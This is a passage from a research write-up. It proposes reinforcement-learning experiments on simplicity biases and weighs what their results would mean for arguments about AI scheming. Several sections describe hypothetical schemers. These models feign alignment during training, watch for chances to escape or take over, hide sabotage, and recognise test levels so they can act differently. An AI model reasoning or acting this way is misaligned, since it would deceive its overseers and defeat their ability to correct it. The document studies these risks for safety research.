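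The weights measure how much each difference matters. An extra 100 bits in the rival rule multiplies the odds of following the shorter rule by about 1.6, and one extra unit of sensitivity in the rival multiplies the odds by about 1.5. With 194 seeds per contest, the standard error of the weight for degree would also be about 0.07, so these results would give no good evidence that degree matters.

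Some theories predict a specific weight, which makes for a stricter test than the direction of a preference:

- **Description length.** If each extra bit halves the probability of learning a rule, the weight is 0.69 per bit. The weight in the example is about 150 times smaller. A difference of 180 bits would leave practically no agents following the table.
- **Solution volume.** If training works like random draws, the odds equal the ratio of the two volumes. With the natural logarithm of the volume as the measure, and larger volumes counted as simpler, the weight is exactly 1.
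- **Local learning coefficient.** For the idealized learner of Elliott and colleagues, the weight is the natural logarithm of the number of episodes, or about 14 after a million episodes.

There is no such prediction for average sensitivity, Fourier degree or minimal network size, so for these measures the designer can test only whether the weight is positive.

Three weights can always be chosen to fit three contests perfectly, so three contests cannot test the model. The designer needs more contests than weights, and should predict the results of some contests before running them. The model also implies that log-odds add across contests. If 70% of agents follow A rather than B, and 70% follow B rather than C, then about 84% should follow A rather than C. If that prediction fails badly, no measure that gives each rule one fixed number can explain the choices.

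Running more contests cannot separate the effects of measures that always change together. Here, the weight for description length includes any effects of computation rounds and network size, and the weight for degree includes any effect of the number of lights that matter.

### How much contrary training overturns a preference

A preference for one rule can be common among agents but easy to correct. To measure how strong the preference is, the designer can add training levels on which only the other rule earns the reward and find how many it takes to change which rule agents learn.

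Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this method in three environments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | How they measured pursuit of the proxy | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Reward of 1 for the first visit to the corner | About 10% |
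| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Reward of 1 for reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | Average number of keys held | About 10% |

At smaller shares, agents in the first two environments still did well on levels where the goals agreed. On distinguishing levels, their proxy return rose as their ordinary return fell. A proxy reward was difficult to define in Keys and Chests, so the researchers counted keys. Test levels had only three chests, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably collecting too many.

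The study also tested training methods that look for levels on which the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible, and train on those levels more often. In Cheese in the Corner, all the methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the most flexible method could calculate the best possible return exactly, it did well in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. When it had to estimate the best possible return in Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training. These methods are promising for preventing goal misgeneralization but unsuitable for measuring a preference, because they change the share of distinguishing levels that the agent trains on.

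In the coin task, each contrary level would have one object that satisfies only the pairs rule and one that satisfies only the table. The designer would train new agents with contrary levels as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training levels, reward them for choosing the object that satisfies the table, and find the share at which 90% of agents follow the table. A second set of runs would reward the object that satisfies the pairs rule instead. If teaching the table took 1% of levels and teaching the pairs rule took 0.1%, the table would need ten times as many contrary levels.

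Agents may need more contrary levels for the table simply because it is harder to learn, so the designer should compare that ratio with the learning curves from runs with each rule alone.

The length of training also affects which goal is adopted. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing goal misgeneralization when Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not achieve what most of the other methods achieved in 200 million. A small share can still mean many distinguishing levels, so the designer should report their number along with the share. If an episode in the coin task takes seven steps, 200 million steps contain about 29 million episodes, and 0.01% of those is about 2,900.

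### Changing the complexity that the network prefers

If a network's own bias causes the preference, changing the bias should change the preference. Teney and colleagues describe several ways to do this. They measured the complexity of the functions that networks compute with random weights, and found the following effects:

| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Number of units per layer | Sine, Gaussian and tanh units |
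| Smaller weights | Size of the constants | Larger weights |
| Layer normalization, which rescales each layer's values | | More layers |
| Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it | | Multiplying internal values by each other |

The most convenient adjustment is a prefactor, a fixed number that multiplies each unit's total input. With sine, Gaussian or tanh units, a larger prefactor biases the network toward more complex functions without adding parameters.

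Teney and colleagues tested the effect on a task similar to one with rival goals. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and in training both the digit and the colour's intensity indicated the correct answer. In the test images, one of the two cues was random. Networks with a small prefactor relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at intermediate prefactors and fell at larger ones.

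The study used supervised training, and colour and digit differ in much more than complexity. Its measures of complexity also rose and fell together, so varying the prefactor alone cannot show which of them matters. Varying it in the coin task, where the rules are matched, would be more informative. If low sensitivity drives the choice between eight-light parity and its rival, a larger prefactor should move agents towards parity, as should sine units with large weights. If agents prefer the pairs rule to its table because networks favour compressible functions, a larger prefactor should weaken that preference too, even though the two have the same sensitivity.

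The designer can check whether the prefactor works before training. For each setting, the designer draws random weights many times, shows the untrained actor all 256 patterns of one tag with the rest of the level fixed, and calculates the average sensitivity of its preferred move. If this average barely changes between settings, the contest will not test the prefactor's effect.

This could easily happen with the networks researchers normally use for these mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues based theirs on IMPALA, which has residual connections, and Teney and colleagues found that such connections kept complexity low for every type of unit they tried. The designer may have to remove the residual connections, which could make training harder.

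Changing only the initial weights is unlikely to be enough. When Teney and colleagues took a network that favours simple functions and started training it from a complex solution, it did not end at a complex solution. The skill check matters here because, in their results, some types of unit failed on a complex task at every prefactor. A network with no preference for any frequency was trainable but practically useless. The designer should also repeat the runs with each rule alone at every prefactor, because changing the prefactor may affect how quickly agents learn the two rules.

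### How many seeds

The unit of analysis is the seed. Suppose ten agents, one per seed, each make 1,000 choices. Treating all 10,000 choices as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for an even split. But if every agent always follows one rule, there are only ten independent observations, and the standard error is about 16 points.

To distinguish a true share p from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the designer needs about

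n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True share that follows one rule | Seeds | GPU-hours at 40 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 522 |
| 60% | 194 | 129 |
| 70% | 47 | 31 |
| 80% | 20 | 13 |

An exact test needs slightly more seeds. The 40-minute figure comes from the simplified mazes used in earlier studies, and agents may need longer to learn an arbitrary table. If 20% of agents showed no clear preference, it would take about 243 seeds to get 194 usable ones.

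Comparing two versions of the experiment, such as two with different prefactors, takes more seeds because both shares are uncertain. Telling a 60% share in one version from a 50% share in the other takes about 388 seeds per version, or about 517 GPU-hours in total.

Each seed should also get its own matching table. If all the agents shared one table, running 194 seeds would measure only how often agents prefer the pairs rule to that table, which might be unusually hard to learn. Using a different table for each seed makes the result apply to tables of that kind in general.

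### Outcomes to state in advance

The designer should decide before training what will count as a preference and what will count as an even split, and treat any result that meets neither standard as unresolved. A reasonable standard for an even split is to show that the true share lies between 40% and 60%. If the true share is exactly 50%, about 215 seeds give an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% level. Failing to find a significant difference from 50% is not enough, because a small experiment would almost always fail to find one.

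With three main contests, the designer should also use a stricter test for a preference, to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Detecting a 60% share then takes about 259 seeds per contest, which is also enough to establish an even split. The three contests together take about 777 runs and 518 GPU-hours.

The next table gives the interpretation of each pattern of results. "Table" means the arbitrary table in that contest.

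| Pairs rule or table | Eight-light parity or table | Four-light parity or table | Measure favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs rule | Parity | Parity | Description length, rounds of computation or network size |
| Even | Table | Even | Average sensitivity |
| Even | Even | Parity | Fourier degree or the number of lights that matter |
| Even | Table | Parity | Average sensitivity, together with degree or the number of lights |
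| Pairs rule | Table | Parity | Description length or a measure tied to it, and average sensitivity, which has the larger effect in the second contest |
| Pairs rule | Even | Parity | The same two, with roughly equal and opposite effects in the second contest |
| Even | Even | Even | None with an effect large enough to detect |
| Table | Any | Any | None, unless solution volume or the learning coefficient favoured the table beforehand |

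The table has no rows for solution volume or the local learning coefficient because their predictions depend on the network, so the designer should publish the predicted share of agents following each rule before the contests begin. If the share predicted from the volumes were 90% for the pairs rule but only 70% of agents followed it, the prediction would have the right direction, but the weight of 1 would be wrong.

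A preference for one tag in the control where both tags have the same rule would count against every measure, whatever the pattern in the table. So would a preference that reverses when the designer swaps the sprites. A preference that reverses with some matching tables would point to an unmeasured property of the tables. If agents trained with both rules approach an object only when it satisfies both, they have adopted neither rival goal, and their choices on the main test levels don't show which rule is simpler.

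## What a result would say about scheming

If agents trained from many seeds followed the pairs rule rather than its matching table, training would evidently favour simplicity in at least one sense. That would support one step of the simplicity argument. The argument's other steps concern things the small agents lack, such as goals that extend beyond the end of an episode.

### The argument step by step

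Carlsmith considers models that pursue goals and understand how their training works. The simplicity argument assumes that performing well in training is a good way for such a model to gain power later, and then makes three claims:

1. Training favours models that are simple in some sense.
2. Schemers' goals can be simpler in that sense, because training can choose among so many of them.
3. This advantage outweighs the cost of the extra reasoning that schemers have to do.

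Hubinger (2022) makes a detailed case for the claim about goals in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He treats a model as the sum of a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. He argues that all models that do well on hard tasks need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ in complexity because of their goals. A model could store the whole training objective as its goal, or it could store a pointer to its own understanding of what its trainers want. Both options become more complex as the objective does. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, such as having many paperclips, which is equally simple whatever the training objective is. If the objective is complex enough, the schemer is therefore the simplest of the three.

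The proposed environments test whether training favours simplicity, but they cannot show that schemers' goals are simpler or that any advantage from simplicity outweighs its drawbacks. Hubinger uses the coin game to explain how schemers differ from agents with crude proxy goals. Moving the coin during training teaches an agent that the coin matters, and he assumes that future training will include enough such corrections to remove every crude proxy goal. A schemer would survive these corrections because it would act correctly on any level it believed was part of its training.

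These environments can only partly test even the claim that training favours simplicity. Carlsmith points out that a bias towards simple functions may help a network because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. This explanation does not carry over easily to goals, because there is no true goal for a model to discover. The light rules are more like patterns than goals, because an agent uses them to recognise the target and then goes there under either rule.

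### Simplicity that does not favour schemers

The argument works only if "simplicity" means the same thing throughout. If agents prefer rules with low sensitivity, for example, showing that schemers' goals have short descriptions would no longer support the argument. The following table gives a rough judgement of what each result would imply.

| Measure that predicts the agents' choices | Implication for schemers |
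|---|---|
| Description length | Could favour them, if models differ only in their goals |
| Minimal network size | Could favour them, if the extra reasoning needs no parameters of its own |
| Average sensitivity | Makes little difference if they rarely defect |
| Fourier degree | Counts against them, because deciding when to defect combines many inputs |
| Rounds of computation | Counts against them, because they reason in more steps |
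| Solution volume or local learning coefficient | Unknown without measurements on actual schemers |

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that networks' inductive biases work against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape.

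How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose a policy follows an ordinary yes-or-no rule but reverses its answer when ten further input bits are all on. The reversal happens on only one input in 1,024, so it raises the average sensitivity by 0.02, but it raises the Fourier degree by 10. A bias towards low degree might strongly discourage such a policy, but a bias towards low average sensitivity would do little to discourage it. So the contest between four-light parity and its table, which differ in degree but not in sensitivity, is more directly relevant to this objection than the contest between the pairs rule and its table.

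### How much simpler could a schemer's goal be?

Carlsmith bases his estimate of the possible saving on how many parameters a model needs to store a concept. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model.

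The real saving should be much smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to know what its trainers want and give it to them. The saving depends on how much complexity is added by turning a known concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent than pleasure, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs more parameters to pursue it.

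One way to picture this extra complexity is to treat a goal as an address that points to one of the model's concepts. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. An intended goal of average address length then takes at most 50 bits more to specify than the simplest possible goal. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith doubts that models work like this and uses the figure only to aid intuition. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

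The intended goal may also be simple, such as collecting gold coins during the episode, in which case a schemer's goal could not be much simpler. Hubinger likewise expects, though not very confidently, that language models trained only to predict text will not scheme, because prediction is such a simple objective.

If training selected very strongly for simple goals, it might produce goals unrelated to the training. Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to collect gold coins but ends up wanting to maximize hydrogen, because that happens to be the simplest long-term goal. He finds this implausible. Perhaps goals that mattered during training are easier to adopt, but that would also help the intended goal and the goal of earning reward. The coin task can't test this, because both of its rules indicate the target throughout training. A designer would have to add a very simple cue that is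 visible but unrelated to the reward, but an agent that followed it would earn too little reward for the cue to be a fair rival.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal. It also has to keep checking whether it can safely escape or take over, even though its overseers may be setting traps. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a state where the police watch everyone and constantly try to trick people into breaking the law.

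He roughly estimates the computation needed for the first of these tasks, deciding to play along. If a model has 1,000 layers and can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence, and the decision takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. His upper estimate for the saving from a simpler goal was 0.0001% of the parameters. He therefore thinks the extra reasoning probably uses more resources than the simpler goal saves, although the burden would be smaller for a model that could remember its decision or reason in parallel with its other work.

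Computation and parameters are different resources, so a small share of the computation may not matter more than a smaller share of the parameters. The light rules can't show how to weigh one against the other, because in each of the three main contests the shorter rule also needs fewer rounds of computation. Carlsmith adds that training may not be precise enough for either difference to matter. Changing when training stops, or how much space a model has for written reasoning, could have a larger effect.

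The extra reasoning might also take up parameters, as Carlsmith mentions. If the 50-parameter estimate were right, a circuit of 51 parameters that only schemers need would cancel their whole advantage. Some critics go further and argue that each additional computation restricts the values the weights can take, so schemers should have a smaller solution volume no matter how many goals they could have.

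Hubinger replies that a schemer needs more computation but not a more complex set of weights. It can work out what its trainers want by using its general planning ability. The result appears in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input, so the part of the weights that holds its goal doesn't need to store anything about the trainers' wishes. This reply is plausible only for a model that already plans well for other reasons. Belrose and Pope doubt that training favours long chains of reasoning at all, because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones.

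### Counting goals

The counting argument is related but does not depend on simplicity. According to this argument, far more goals lead to scheming than to good performance without scheming, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something works against that outcome.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks cannot generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of ways to answer them all consistently with the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these are wrong on nearly all the other problems, yet the network generalized to new ones. Networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere exist, often close to the ones that training finds. In one experiment, such networks did no better than chance on new data, while ordinarily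 trained networks reached 98.5%.

In the discussion of the essay, a commenter made the same point with the coin game. A small share of levels with randomly placed coins taught agents to seek the coin, although a vast number of stranger goals would also have fitted those levels. Another commenter replied that the game is weak evidence about scheming. A capable schemer would give the right answers for now as the best way to achieve any goal, so every goal fits the training data, whereas the coin agents could not reason this way. Defenders of the counting argument also say that one should count weight settings rather than functions. Simple functions have more settings, so this way of counting predicts that networks generalize. But it makes the argument depend on how much of the space of weight settings each goal occupies, which nobody can determine from a list of goals.

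The answer a counting argument gives can depend on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, the goal that random weights favoured in the four-cell maze depended on the input coding.

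Carlsmith prefers a less precise version of the counting argument, which says that training seems able to produce a schemer in many ways, so without further evidence we should take the possibility seriously. He describes this as a move towards agnosticism. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he imagines that Bob eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It is reasonable to guess that Bob chose a Chinese restaurant, even after learning that he once went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith suggests that the fact that networks generalize is similarly little evidence about their goals, unless it reveals a preference that also works against schemers.

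Direct measurements of which goals training tends to produce would therefore be useful to both sides. Their current estimates of the probability of scheming are far apart. Hubinger considers scheming the default outcome of machine learning. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% for goal-directed models that are somewhat more capable than humans, understand their situation and are trained with standard methods. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts it below 1% for AI that transforms society, and Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less.

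### What a weight per bit would imply

We can't infer much about schemers from whether training favours simple rules unless we also know how strong the preference is. The next table shows how strongly training would favour the simpler of two goals if each bit had a fixed weight. The lowest weight comes from the hypothetical contest in which 70% of agents followed the pairs rule.

| Weight in log-odds per bit | Odds for a goal 10 bits simpler | Odds for a goal 50 bits simpler |
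|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (each extra bit halves the odds) | 1,024 to 1 | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.0047 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

At the highest weight, even a 10-bit advantage could outweigh everything else, while at the lowest weight 50 bits would hardly matter. In the disagreement about schemers, moving from a probability of 0.1% to one of 25% multiplies the odds by 333. That would take an advantage of about 8 bits at the highest weight, 58 at the middle one and more than 1,200 at the lowest.

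Applying any of these figures to an advanced model would be a mistake. The experiment measures bits in the designer's language for light rules, and a bit in that language need not correspond to anything in a large model's weights. The contests also compare rules that differ by about 180 bits or more, so using the result for a ten-bit difference assumes that every bit counts equally. Testing a ten-bit difference directly is impractical because, at the lowest weight, it would change an even split to about 51.2%, which would take about 14,000 seeds to detect. The weight may also change with the length of training, as it does for the idealized learner of Elliott and colleagues.

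Extrapolating to larger differences is no safer. Treating the 999,999 parameters in Carlsmith's upper estimate as bits would make the simpler goal practically certain, even at the lowest weight. With his figure of 50 parameters, the same weight would give odds of only 1.3 to 1. The odds therefore depend more on what one counts as part of the goal than on the weight.

A low weight would not remove the concern about schemers either, because the number of goals would then matter more. Suppose 1,024 different goals are each ten bits longer than one simple goal. If each bit halves the odds, the long goals together are as likely as the simple one. At a weight of 0.1, they are together about 377 times as likely. So if only a few goals lead to good performance without scheming and very many lead to scheming, a weak preference for simplicity would leave the scheming goals more likely as a group. This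 calculation treats every goal as a separate candidate with its own probability, an assumption that Belrose and Pope reject.

### Models that already know many concepts

The agents in the coin task start with random weights and have to build both rules from nothing. A pretrained language model already represents many concepts, and further training may only have to connect one of them to its actions. If Carlsmith is right about how little this step requires, a preference for short rules in small agents could reflect the difficulty of building a rule and largely disappear in a pretrained model. Cruz and colleagues' results with GPT-2 suggest that a preference for easily extracted features remains, but a feature can be easy to extract for reasons other than having a short description, such as appearing often in the pretraining text.

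Pretraining also raises the question of whether the order of training matters more than the final model's complexity. Hubinger contrasts two extremes: low path dependence, where training always ends at much the same solution, the one its inductive biases favour most, and high path dependence, where early events determine the solution. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but sees evidence for both. Some networks settle on an exact method for arithmetic after a long period of poor results, whatever they did before. But copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes generalized very differently.

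The simplicity argument applies in the first case, where path dependence is low, and the proposed contests would provide some evidence about which case holds. If path dependence were low, nearly every seed should produce an agent that follows the same rule. A 70% to 30% split among seeds in favor of the shorter rule would show a bias toward it, but also that chance events in training often outweigh that bias. The argument that training finds the simplest possible goal would then look weaker, even though the result supported its claim that training is biased toward simplicity.

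Hubinger makes a different argument for expecting schemers when path dependence is high. A model first acquires rough proxy goals, such as getting gold coins. If it came to share its trainers' goal perfectly before it understood that it was in training, training would leave that goal in place. He thinks this order is unlikely, because improving an almost correct goal increases reward less and less, while learning about the world continues to increase it. Once the model understands its training, changing its goal from "get gold coins now" to "get gold coins in the long run" gives it a reason to do everything its trainers want. Its performance then no longer depends on what its goal is, so training stops correcting the goal.

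This case depends on which small change raises reward soonest and on whether early goals persist, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes. It hardly depends on simplicity. Carlsmith notes that the two cases conflict. If training selected strongly for simple goals, it would keep simplifying a schemer's goal after the scheming began. Performing well would then not protect the goal, so a model that expected this would have less reason to scheme. Carlsmith also points out that training works against schemers until they understand their situation, because it penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward.

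### Schemers and reward-seekers

Recent work compares schemers with other models that would also earn high reward. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is based on the principle that we should expect motivations that lead to the behaviour training selects for. To apply it, one works out what a motivation would make the model do, then how much those actions would increase the motivation's influence on the deployed model.

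Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that do almost equally well by this standard, which makes them rival goals on a larger scale. Fitness-seekers want influence on the deployed model or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want something that this influence would bring them. The third kind is a mixture of narrower motivations that together produce the same behaviour.

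The comparison weakens the simplicity argument in one respect. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have a single goal that applies in every situation, so a preference for such goals would favour both over the mixture. A preference for simplicity would favour schemers over fitness-seekers only if a long-term goal were simpler than the goal of getting reward. Hubinger thinks it would be, because "reward" could mean a formula, a number in a computer or a person's approval, and is complex to specify in the model's own terms. By Carlsmith's estimate, the difference would again be at most about 50 parameters.

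The coin task compares two rules in a single environment, so it doesn't measure two other effects that may influence which motivations reinforcement learning favours. *Physics of RL*, a post on how reward-seeking might emerge, describes the first with a simple model of training on many environments. If what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others, training strengthens a general motivation whenever it succeeds in any of them, but strengthens a narrow habit only in that habit's own environment. With 100 equally common environments, the general motivation could receive 100 times as many updates. Second, some motivations may improve faster than others. For example, a model that reasons explicitly about reward might find good strategies sooner, even if it is bad at this at first.

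Reasoning time may also need different treatment. One comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that slow reasoning can count against a motivation only by lowering the reward. If so, the effect comes from the reward rather than an inductive bias, and designers can strengthen or weaken it by changing how much time a task allows.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the misalignment seen in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. This is some evidence against assuming that the simplest long-term goal wins, though the reason may be that current models cannot scheme well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that this model of selection leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. Results from a small agent that cannot reflect give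 no information about such changes.

### A version for language models

An experiment on a language model could test directly whether a concept's complexity still matters once the model has learned it. In one hypothetical design, the designer would write the patterns of eight lights as text and teach a pretrained model two invented words, one for patterns that satisfy the pairs rule and one for patterns that satisfy the table. Teaching would continue until the model applied both words with equal speed and accuracy. The designer would then train the model and run the main test on a text version of the coin task that contains neither word.

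A second group of models receives the same amount of teaching, but about unrelated patterns, so it has to learn the two rules from the reward alone. If 70% of these models followed the pairs rule, compared with 52% of the models that already knew both concepts, most of the preference for that rule would come from the difficulty of learning a concept. Distinguishing 70% from 52% takes about 114 seeds per group.

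Training runs that start from the same pretrained model all share its peculiarities, so the designer should repeat the experiment with several pretrained models. The designer should also change the invented words and the symbols for the lights between runs, because a model may already associate some of them with reward or danger.

To measure how much a model must change to adopt each concept as a goal, the designer can train copies of it to follow one rule or the other on levels where the rules conflict. By penalizing large changes to the weights, the designer can estimate the smallest change that is enough. This would test the assumption behind the 50-parameter estimate, but not the figure itself. A common way to retrain a large model efficiently is to add a small adapter to some of its layers, and even the smallest kind has 8,192 parameters for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs.

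Testing whether a simpler goal is worth extra reasoning needs a different task. Suppose the designer first trains a model to collect tokens in easy games. The model then chooses between two objects, with a handbook in its context. The handbook lists the 120 patterns that mark a target and states that players who choose targets will receive tokens in a later round. Every training episode ends before that round, and the model is rewarded for choosing the target. Three goals then lead to the same choices in training and correspond roughly to Hubinger's three kinds of model.

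| Goal | Test: the handbook lists new patterns | Test: the handbook promises tokens for the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the patterns learned in training | Keeps to the old patterns | Chooses the target |
| Choose whatever the handbook lists as a target | Follows the new patterns | Chooses the target |
| Get tokens later | Follows the new patterns | Chooses the decoy |

A model with the first goal has to store the list in its weights, which takes almost 190 bits if the list is a matching table. A model with the token goal can read the list each time, but it has to reason from the tokens to the target. The designer can vary the length of the list and the number of reasoning steps separately. If longer lists made the token goal more common and extra steps made it rarer, the results would show how many bits offset one step, a figure missing from Carlsmith's comparison. Some models should learn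 the token games last instead of first, to show how much the result depends on the order of training.

A model that pursues tokens in this task is not a schemer, because nobody tries to change its goal and it has no reason to hide it. The experiment therefore leaves out the extra work of avoiding detection, which Carlsmith expects to be substantial. The tests also become unreliable with more capable models, because a real schemer that recognised a distinguishing level as a test would choose the object its trainers wanted. The designer would need to know that the model could not tell such levels from ordinary ones, or be able to read its goal from its internal activity.
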